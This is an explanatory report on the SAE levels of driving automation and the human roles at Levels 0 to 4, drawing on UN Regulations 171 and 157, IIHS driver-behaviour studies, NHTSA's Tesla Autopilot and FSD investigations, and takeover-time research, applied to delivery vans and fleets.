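# Human supervision of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 4, and of delivery fleets that mix people and robots

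## What the SAE levels say about who does the driving

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the driving of a road vehicle continuously. It ranges from cruise control that keeps a gap behind the car ahead, to cars that steer themselves on a highway while the driver watches, to vans that carry parcels with nobody on board. People stay involved across the whole range, but their role changes. They may steer, watch a system that steers, wait for an alert, or advise a stuck vehicle from an operations center. For a delivery company, these are different jobs that need different staffing and can go wrong in different ways.

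The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. SAE first issued its recommended practice J3016 in January 2014, largely adopting a scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a sixth level. SAE developed the April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736.

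That edition may no longer be the newest. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists the ISO version as "to be revised", with a start date of June 12, 2023 and a completion date of October 30, 2025 for that stage. The reseller Nimonik lists SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) as the current revision, dated September 20, 2026, with 52 pages instead of the earlier 41 and a reworded description of Level 5. A reseller's listing is weak evidence that SAE has published the text, and this one contains no sign of changes to Levels 0 to 4. The definitions below are from the April 2021 edition.

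### The driving task, the fallback and the operating domain

J3016 starts from the "dynamic driving task", or driving task for short, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave. SAE International divides the task into six subtasks. Steering and speed control (accelerating and braking) together make up motion control. Monitoring the surroundings and carrying out responses to whatever turns up there make up "object and event detection and response", or, in plainer terms, watching and responding. The remaining subtasks are planning maneuvers and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

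The SAE levels depend mainly on the distinction between controlling a vehicle's motion and watching the road. A system can hold its lane and speed well and still miss some of what happens on the road. In an SAE International interview, *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said that someone using Super Cruise, a hands-free highway feature from General Motors, is still driving because they have to react if another car cuts in or something falls off the truck ahead.

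A system that can drive may still be unable to cope when something breaks, so SAE treats the response to trouble as a separate function, the fallback. It begins after a failure that prevents the system from doing its part reliably, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for. A person who performs the fallback can drive on by hand if the vehicle still works, or bring it to a stop. An automated system has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the road, it might stop in the lane, pull onto the shoulder, or return to the depot. A vehicle may also have a last-resort function that halts it in its path if a failure disables the automated system itself. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback.

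A system's operating domain (SAE's "operational design domain") is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. These include road type, speed, weather, time of day, geography and features such as visible lane markings, and the system works as designed only when all of them hold. In one of SAE's examples, a truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away, along a fixed route and only by day.

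A system's level is of little use without its domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to drive in. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of the way. A Level 3 feature that has to handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build.

### From five questions to six levels

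SAE derives the levels from five questions about what a feature does while it is switched on. In slightly plainer words than the standard's:

1. Does the system either steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, the feature is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback? If not, Level 3.
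5. Does it work only within a limited operating domain? If so, Level 4. If it can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could, Level 5.

The word "sustained" in question 1 excludes automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, which act for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. A car that has both is still at Level 0. So is a car with conventional cruise control, which holds a speed without reacting to anything outside. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it reacts to the vehicle in front by keeping its distance. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a critique of J3016, places lane keeping assistance at Level 1, whereas SAE excludes it as a momentary intervention. The disagreement may be mostly about names, since the feature the paper describes keeps the car centered in its lane, and SAE puts lane centering at Level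 1.

To satisfy Question 4, a feature must always be able to manage the fallback itself. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves when there is a free shoulder, but a failure could happen on a bridge that has none. A feature that manages the fallback only in most cases therefore remains at Level 3, and SAE rules out fractional levels and labels such as "partial Level 4". Wendling said "There are no in-betweens!" of "Level 2-Plus", a label some suppliers use for their more capable driver-support features.

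The standard uses the term "automated driving system" from Level 3 upward for hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. The table summarizes the roles SAE describes at Levels 0 to 4.

| Level and SAE name | What the person does | What the system does while engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Performs the whole driving task at all times | Nothing sustained; other vehicle systems may warn the driver or intervene for a moment |
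| 1, driver assistance | Does the rest of the driving task, supervises the system, and takes over everything at once when necessary | Either steers or controls speed |
| 2, partial driving automation | Watches the road and responds, supervises the system, and takes over everything at once when necessary | Steers and controls speed together |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Need not watch the road, but must notice alerts and evident failures, perform the fallback in good time, and decide whether and how to stop | Performs the whole driving task within its operating domain; alerts the person in time when it fails or is about to leave that domain |
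| 4, high driving automation | Has no driving duties; anyone on board is a passenger, who may take over if the design allows it | Performs the whole driving task and the fallback, and reaches a minimal risk condition without help |

In SAE's levels, to "supervise" means to monitor the feature, correct its mistakes and complete the rest of the driving task. The term applies only at Levels 1 and 2. At Level 3 the person is a fallback-ready user, who must be qualified to drive and "receptive", which SAE distinguishes from monitoring. Someone who is receptive to a fire alarm can hear it and respond without having watched it. Similarly, the fallback-ready user must notice an alert, or a blown tire that pulls the car to one side, but does not have to watch for either.

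### What a level leaves open

An SAE level applies to the feature that is engaged at a given moment, although people talk about "a Level 2 car". One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway feature, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 parking feature, and it is at Level 0 when the driver uses none of them. Assigning a level to the whole vehicle is harmless mainly when the vehicle is designed to run without a driver on every trip, because the same feature is then engaged whenever it drives.

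A level also records the role that the design gives each party, regardless of how well they perform it. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel at Level 3 is still the fallback-ready user. SAE states that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level; the manufacturer assigns the level based on its knowledge of the design.

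A van intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 during road trials, even while a safety driver (a person on board who watches the system and can stop it or take over) sits at the wheel all day. A fleet manager therefore cannot tell from the level whether anybody currently needs to watch the van, so it is useful to also describe vehicles as supervised or unsupervised. A supervised vehicle is one that someone, on board or remote, must continuously watch and correct. The test van is therefore a supervised vehicle with a Level 4 feature. An unsupervised vehicle is one that nobody has to watch continuously, though it may request help from a person.

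J3016 provides definitions and imposes no requirements. SAE International calls the levels descriptive and technical rather than normative and legal. In its example, a feature sold as Level 4 that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback is really Level 3, but this does not show that the feature is unsafe or "non-compliant". A higher level also does not mean a better or more advanced system.

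Kim and colleagues argue that people read the numbers as a ranking despite that last disclaimer, and that one number mixes up what the system can do with what the person must do. Their main evidence is thin, a three-hour workshop with seven experts based in Europe. But the argument mostly holds without it, because people are likely to read a scale from 0 to 5 as a ranking even with a disclaimer. They also looked at owner's manuals for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, Cadillac, BMW and others, and found brand names for the features but no SAE levels. SAE expects manufacturers to explain a feature's limits through documents such as the manual, so drivers have to work out their role from the description of the feature.

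### People at a distance

The 2021 edition added terms for people who work with a vehicle remotely, which Wendling described as among the hardest issues the committee faced. Remote assistance is information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle still performs the whole driving task. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In another, the assistant provides a new path around unannounced roadworks.

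Remote driving means that a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and SAE does not count it as driving automation. The person can be close by. Someone who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while it parks itself at Level 2 is a remote driver, because that person is watching for hazards such as a dog running into the car's path. SAE avoids the popular term "teleoperation", which different authors use for different things.

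The fallback-ready user can also be remote. Earlier editions allowed vehicles built only for driverless operation at Levels 4 and 5 alone. The 2021 edition also allows them at Level 3, provided that the remote user can notice both the system's alerts and evident failures of the vehicle. The second condition looks demanding, because a remote user can't feel a tire burst as someone in the seat would and needs another way to detect it.

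Wendling's example for SAE International was a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one. It can get past only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If someone in the operations center steers it past the parked vehicle with a joystick, she said, the driverless vehicle is Level 3. If that person sends instructions and the vehicle does the maneuver itself, it is Level 4.

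The written standard seems a little more permissive than this. It allows a human to drive a Level 4 vehicle temporarily, for instance to deal with a system failure, as long as the vehicle could have reached a minimal risk condition alone. On that reading, the level depends on whether the design relies on somebody being there to use the joystick, and Wendling's verdict fits a vehicle that does rely on this. These roles are also only technical, and the legal duties of the people who fill them are a separate question.

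### One van, one trip

A courier might have a parcel van that can be driven by hand and can also drive itself in one mapped suburb with no one aboard. When the courier leaves the depot and drives through the city center with no driving automation engaged, the van is at Level 0 and the courier is the driver. It stays at Level 0 even if the automatic emergency brake activates at a crossing.

On the ring road, the courier switches on a feature that steers and controls speed. The van is now at Level 2, and the courier is still the driver but must also supervise the feature.

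At the edge of the suburb, the courier parks, gets out, checks that the van is ready and sends it alone to a row of parcel lockers. The van is now at Level 4 and has no human driver, and SAE calls the courier a "driverless operation dispatcher". If the courier had stayed in the seat, they would be a passenger. When roadworks block the street, a remote assistant at the company's operations center sends the van a path around them, and the van follows it, still at Level 4.

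Then one of the van's computers fails. A backup takes over, pulls the van to the curb and turns on the hazard lights. This is the fallback, and it ends in a minimal risk condition without human help. A remote driver then drives the van back to the depot over a wireless link. No automation is engaged on this trip, so it is Level 0 again. The feature is still Level 4 because the van had already brought itself to a safe stop. SAE gives a nearly identical example, in which a campus delivery vehicle parks itself after a failure and returns to its yard under a remote driver.

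The van has no single SAE level here. The courier had to watch the road on the way out, the remote driver had to watch it on the way back, and nobody had to watch it in between.

### Sidewalk robots and drones

J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads. It defines a vehicle as a machine designed to provide conveyance on "public streets, roads, and highways", and quotes a US statute that adds that the vehicle must be manufactured primarily for such use. Parking areas and private campuses count as roads if the public can enter them. On a plain reading, sidewalk delivery robots and drones fall outside this scope, though the text mentions neither, so a company that advertises a "Level 4" sidewalk robot is using the term for a machine the standard doesn't cover.

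The SAE levels can reasonably be applied to delivery machines, up to a point. One can ask who watches any such machine's path and who acts when it fails. Other parts of the scheme fit less well, such as the minimal risk condition, which is a stopped vehicle. Stopping suits a robot on the pavement, though perhaps not one halfway across a crosswalk, but a drone has to find somewhere to land first.

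## Levels 0 to 2: a driver who must watch all the time

At Levels 0, 1 and 2, every vehicle has a human driver who has to watch the road for the whole trip. The levels differ in how much the driver also has to do with their hands and feet.

At Level 0 the driver does everything. For SAE International, neither warnings nor automatic emergency braking change that.

At Level 1 a feature controls either steering or speed, and the driver handles the other and supervises the feature. A courier using adaptive cruise control steers, watches the road and checks that the van slows down when the traffic does. Having to steer probably helps the courier keep watching the road, because the van soon drifts if they look down for long.

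At Level 2 the system also steers, so the van mostly stays in its lane when the driver looks away. The driver may have nothing to do for many minutes and then have to correct the vehicle within a second or two. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose regulations many countries use to approve vehicles, calls such products driver control assistance systems. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) treats them as Level 2 and leaves the driver responsible for control throughout. A system that temporarily provides only steering or only speed control drops to Level 1, and the driver then has to notice the change mid-trip and do more of the driving.

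### The supervision loop and where it breaks

Throughout the trip, a driver supervising a Level 2 system repeatedly notices what is happening on the road, judges whether the system will deal with it, decides whether to step in, and acts. Suppose a van is doing 100 km/h on a highway with a Level 2 feature engaged, and a broken-down truck is standing in its lane. In an ordinary van, a driver who saw the truck would brake. With the Level 2 feature engaged, the driver also has to judge whether the van is about to brake for them, and may have little evidence except that it hasn't done so yet.

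The driver has little time for this. If the truck comes into view five seconds before the van would hit it, it is 139 meters away. Braking at 5 meters per second squared, the rate Regulation 171 uses to define an imminent collision, the van needs 77 meters to stop. That leaves the driver 62 meters, or about 2.2 seconds, to notice, judge and decide. If the truck comes into view only two seconds before impact, the driver cannot stop in time at that rate, and a driver who starts braking after one second would hit the truck at about 80 km/h.

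The first step, noticing, is hard because people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. Their attention tends to fall the longer nothing goes wrong, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Safety drivers in test vehicles have the same difficulty, as the fatal Uber test crash of 2018 showed.

Trust affects the second step. A driver who has seen the van brake late but safely behind a hundred queues has some reason to wait at the next one, and waiting uses up part of the 2.2 seconds. According to the introduction to UNECE's regulation, the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and to supervise it less over time. So improving the system can make drivers less ready to handle the failures that remain. Whether a better system is safer overall depends on whether failures become rare faster than drivers become inattentive, which has to be measured.

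The driver can also make mistakes when acting, such as braking too gently or turning the wheel without realizing that this has switched off the steering assistance.

### How a vehicle checks on its driver

Driver monitoring is meant to keep the driver supervising. The older method uses a torque sensor in the steering column, which detects the small twisting force of hands on the wheel. It's cheap, but it measures only the hands, so someone reading a phone can pass the check by nudging the wheel occasionally.

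A camera aimed at the driver's face measures attention more directly. Software estimates where the eyes are pointing, or the angle of the head if the eyes aren't visible, and checks whether the driver is looking at something relevant to driving. If the driver looks elsewhere for too long, the vehicle issues increasingly insistent alerts. If the driver ignores them, the vehicle may bring itself to a stop. A driver who ignores them repeatedly may lose the feature for a while, which is known as a lockout.

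Regulation 171 entered into force in September 2024 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles. It requires the system to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The system can activate only when the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the monitoring works. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. A driver who has looked away counts as attentive again only after looking back at a relevant area for at least 200 milliseconds. Manufacturers also need a strategy for handling repeated brief glances away.

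The original version of the regulation sets a deadline for each alert at speeds above 10 km/h. Adding the deadlines together gives these latest permitted times, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away.

| Stage | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road | Distance covered at 100 km/h, eyes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s | 139 m |
| Escalated request | 15 s | 8 s | 222 m |
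| Alert to take direct control | no separate deadline | 13 s | 361 m |
| Vehicle begins its response to an unavailable driver, ending in a safe stop | 25 s | 18 s | 500 m |

Manufacturers may warn earlier or skip stages. They may also delay the first hands-on request by up to five seconds if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road. This delay also moves back the later hands-off deadlines.

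The first eyes-on request comes after five seconds, the same interval as in the broken-down truck example. A driver who looks away just as the truck appears could therefore reach it before the first mandatory alert. The alerts can end a long lapse in attention, but they do little about a short one at the wrong moment.

Current monitoring systems also can't directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road, as UNECE concedes in the regulation's introduction. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, makes this its main objection to the rules that followed. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it argued that a driver can look ahead without the awareness needed to prevent a crash.

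Those later rules let the system do more. A first set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted, lets systems start maneuvers themselves and skip hands-on requests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records the adoption of a second set, which extends system-initiated maneuvers beyond highways and strengthens the monitoring requirements. ETSC described the result as hands-off driving on motorways and hands-on driving on all roads, including in cities, with the car able to overtake without asking first.

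The records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) show some unease before the vote. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms might bring these systems too close to automated driving systems, which do not need a driver's constant attention. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier version was safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies, which explains why the rules changed but does not answer China's question.

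### What drivers do after a month

The best-known studies of driver behavior come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They all predate 2025 and involve older cars, so their findings about particular products are out of date, but they may still be a fair guide to how people adapt.

The earliest of the three looked at Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 feature, and at adaptive cruise control alone. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement over a month with Pilot Assist. Once they were used to it, the chance that they had let go of the wheel completely was over 12 times as high as in manual driving. Pilot Assist had a larger effect than cruise control alone, as one would expect if having to steer keeps people attentive.

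IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab published two more month-long studies in 2024. The first had 29 volunteers, again with Pilot Assist. According to CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024), they were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used it. Motor1's *IIHS* reported this as 30 percent more distraction than without the system, a different and much weaker claim. Some participants multitasked more as they grew comfortable with the feature, but others were more distracted with it from the start, so growing trust cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers compared three groups with different software and could not say whether the software made a difference.

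In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 highway feature. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* says that Autopilot relied entirely on a torque sensor to check attention at the time. The participants drove over 12,000 miles with the feature on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, Fast Company Middle East reported, which is about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating.

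The safeguard worked very well judged by response times, but many drivers had learned the timing of the reminders, and some could fit other activities in between. IIHS president David Harkey said that if people learn that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do that. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, said in IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology* that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to ensure the change makes their driving more attentive. Cameras should prevent drivers from satisfying the system with a nudge, though a driver could presumably learn the timing of an eyes-on request too. IIHS gave nearly all the monitoring systems it assessed a poor grade in its 2024 ratings.

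These studies had 14 and 29 participants, so they give only a rough idea of how common the behavior is. The volunteers also drove passenger cars, so applying the results to couriers or truckers involves some guesswork. A professional may be more careful, especially if the employer reviews the alerts. But a courier also has to attend to a scanner, a phone and a schedule.

The lockout required by Regulation 171 could be less effective in delivery vans than in private cars. It applies at the latest after the vehicle has started its response to an unavailable driver more than once, and it lasts only until the end of that engine run. The system has to be off whenever the driver starts the engine, but after a restart the driver can turn it on again. A commuter who triggers the lockout therefore loses the feature for the rest of the drive, while a courier who switches off the engine at every stop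 could have it back after the next delivery. A fleet that wants a more lasting lockout would need to add its own.

### The Autopilot investigation

Much of the evidence on failed supervision comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, which closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. This evidence is also dated, because Tesla has since changed the software. But the investigation examined more crashes than any other inquiry described here.

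NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 that initially appeared to involve Autopilot. Investigators set aside 377 because the cause was indeterminate, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. Another 145 crashes involved a loss of grip, for instance on wet roads, and in 111 the driver seemed to have switched off the steering assistance by accident.

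For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 with at least ten seconds, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In the 135 incidents for which NHTSA had data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, a car hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it.

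The drivers in these crashes had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for being engaged, so the weakness that IIHS saw in 14 volunteers also appeared in serious crashes on public roads. NHTSA looked only at crashes, which leaves out drivers who braked in time, so its percentages show how supervision failed in those cases but not how often it fails. Investigators also judge what was "visible to an attentive driver" afterwards, when they already know where to look.

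The accidental switch-offs are a different kind of failure, because the driver was steering. Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with cruise control. When the driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on. The car was then at Level 1, and the driver seems not to have known it. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analyzed in detail, 43 happened within five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

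When a driver steered, Tesla's Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak engagement checks with a system that drivers could use very freely, and argued that the name Autopilot encouraged too much trust. Regulation 171 now limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg parcel.

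In December 2023, Tesla recalled every vehicle with Autopilot after concluding that the controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, extra checks on some roads, and suspension for drivers who are repeatedly inattentive. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part.

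At the same time, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, listing 20 crashes. By late January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or almost 99 percent. That is a high completion rate for a recall, but it does not show whether drivers now pay more attention.

### Tesla's current system

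Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also responds to traffic signals and signs, but the driver must still supervise it all the time. The newest version in August 2026 was 14.3.7, according to Lambert (2026). In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert reports one driver's account of FSD failing to stop at an active railroad crossing. A single account is little evidence of how common such errors are, but it is an example of the kind of error the driver must catch.

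In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD). The investigation covers about 2.9 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reported that the agency knew of 58 incidents, including some in which cars ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. In December the agency sent Tesla a formal request for information.

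A second investigation concerns fog, sun glare and anything else that blinds the cameras FSD relies on. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. By then NHTSA had listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and describes an engineering analysis as the stage that usually comes before a recall.

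NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla has worked on an update, but its analysis suggests that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

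Level 2 drivers are supposed to watch the road, but manufacturers must still design for drivers who sometimes don't. NHTSA evidently takes this view, since its new analysis focuses on whether FSD can detect a problem such as fog and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The Autopilot recall rested on similar reasoning.

Reports of fatal crashes continued through the autumn. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a Tesla that crossed a highway median and killed a man. Tesla's data, partly redacted, showed its driver assistance as engaged. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three more cases in November, also from redacted federal records.

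An "engaged" entry in such records does not establish that the system caused the crash, or even that it was in full control. In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that federal investigators had found that the driver in a different fatal crash had overridden FSD.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

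This evidence does not show whether Level 2 systems prevent more crashes than they cause. The IIHS studies described here measured behavior rather than crashes, and NHTSA's reviews counted crashes but lacked a reliable crash rate per mile. A fair comparison would need similar drivers on similar roads, and would have to separate the effect of the Level 2 feature from that of automatic emergency braking, which often comes in the same car and works whether or not the feature is on.

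Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD is far safer than human driving. A June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), calls the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. The letter is a politician's summary of journalism, so it isn't independent evidence. But NHTSA had already found a problem with Tesla's Autopilot data. Tesla mostly received automatic reports only of crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device, and in 2021 airbags deployed in just 18 percent of police-recorded US crashes.

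## Level 3: a driver who may look away but must take over when asked

A Level 2 driver has to watch the road for hours in case something goes wrong, and people are bad at that. Level 3 lets the driver look at something else, but they must be able to drive again within seconds of an alert.

SAE International expects a Level 3 user only to be "receptive", the way people notice a ringing telephone without watching it. This includes noticing obvious failures that trigger no alert, such as a burst tire. The user doesn't have to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror, because the loss doesn't affect the system's driving.

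This arrangement works only if the system can detect when it reaches its limits. At Level 2, the driver can catch an error that the system misses, but at Level 3 the driver may be reading and will get no alert. Barbara Wendling, chair of the J3016 committee, told SAE International that a Level 3 vehicle therefore has to handle every safety-critical and time-critical situation itself before it hands over, and that Germany had already written this requirement into law. On her account, the system brakes when a car cuts in, and the person takes over for slower problems, such as roadworks or the end of the highway.

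### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a parcel van is driving itself at 130 km/h on a German highway while the courier reads the afternoon's route on the van's built-in screen. Roadworks that are not on the van's map have closed a lane ahead.

The system first has to detect the roadworks and work out whether it can handle them. It can get through some difficulties without a takeover. In one of SAE's examples, a feature that needs clear lane markings continues through a short faded stretch by using its map or following the vehicle ahead. It asks the user to take over only when the markings stay hidden for longer.

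Here the van requests a takeover with a sound and a message, and keeps driving. The courier looks up and sees cones, signs and brake lights, but doesn't yet know which lane is closing or whether another vehicle is alongside. After working that out, the courier moves hands and feet to the controls, then steers or brakes. The courier is now driving again, but has only just started watching this stretch of road. Settling the van in its lane, matching the speed of the traffic and checking the mirrors properly may take much longer.

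The courier might also be asleep. Under J3016, a Level 3 vehicle "may" have a failure mitigation strategy for this case, such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on, but it does not need one to count as Level 3. The standard is also vague about time, requiring the system to keep driving only for "at least several seconds" after the request, so regulators have had to write more exact rules.

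### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out how countries approve automated lane keeping systems in passenger and goods vehicles. These systems fit Level 3. The regulation applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. The requirements below come from the version that took effect in January 2023, and the parties have amended the regulation since.

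The original regulation capped speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited these systems to traffic jams. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but a system that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop so it can try to reach the shoulder. The regulation calls the request to take over a "transition demand" and the automatic stop a "minimum risk maneuver". The following timetable assumes a constant 130 km/h and a driver who never responds.

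| Time after the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The request starts, and on-board displays stop showing anything unrelated to driving | 0 m |
| 4 s | Latest moment for the request to become more insistent | 144 m |
| 10 s | Earliest moment for the minimum risk maneuver to begin | 361 m |
| 19 s | The vehicle comes to rest, if it brakes at 4 meters per second squared, the normal upper limit | 524 m |

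When the system knows about an event in advance, such as a highway exit, it has to request a takeover early enough for the vehicle to stop before the exit even if nobody responds. At a constant 130 km/h, that means at least 524 meters ahead. When the event is unexpected, like the roadworks, the system makes the request when it detects them, and the van may well be less than 361 meters away by then. The road may therefore not stay clear for the courier's full ten seconds. During that time, the system has to keep driving, slow down if necessary, and stop by itself if the lane ahead is blocked.

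As an exception, the vehicle may begin stopping immediately if there is a severe failure. The regulation's examples include brake failure, loss of power and a sudden loss of tire pressure.

A vehicle also has to check that the driver could respond. It asks the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than one second or unbuckle the belt. It must also find at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it asks them to take over. A driver who falls asleep just after passing the check could sleep for 55 seconds (30 until the warning, 15 until the request and 10 after it) before the vehicle begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the vehicle would travel almost 2 kilometers in that time. It is driving itself throughout, so the delay matters mainly if it meets something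 it can't handle.

The rules let the driver take over by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. After the driver takes over, no other feature may automatically continue to steer or control speed, although the vehicle may gradually reduce its steering support. This rules out what happened in some Autopilot crashes, where cruise control stayed on after the steering had switched off.

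### How long people take to respond

Ten seconds seems generous compared with the take-over times measured in experiments. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, participants sat in a driving simulator, often doing a distracting task, while the simulated car drove itself until an alert sounded or a hazard appeared. Researchers measured how long each person then took to brake, steer or press a button. The studies yielded 520 average times, one for each condition tested, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. For the 458 that involved Level 3 or above, the mean was 2.80 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 101 meters.

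The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the conditions matter. The table gives the differences Zhang and colleagues found in studies that compared two conditions directly. The distances are for a speed of 130 km/h.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s | +48 m |
| More time available before the system's limit, compared with less | +1.35 s | +49 m |
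| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | +10 m |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without a task (few studies) | +1.19 s | +43 m |
| Audible request, compared with a visual one only (few studies) | −1.41 s | −51 m |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | −36 m |

Handheld devices can delay a takeover, which is a problem for couriers who use phones and parcel scanners. Regulation 157 requires the vehicle's own displays to switch off when a takeover request begins, but this doesn't affect a device in the courier's hand, which the courier must put down before taking control. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the alert. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where takeovers can be urgent, and a delivery company could adopt that rule without waiting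 for a regulator.

Drivers also take longer to resume control when they are given more time. In one study, participants with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, presumably because they had no reason to hurry. They could use the time to check the mirrors and adjust the seat, so a slow takeover may mean that the driver is being careful.

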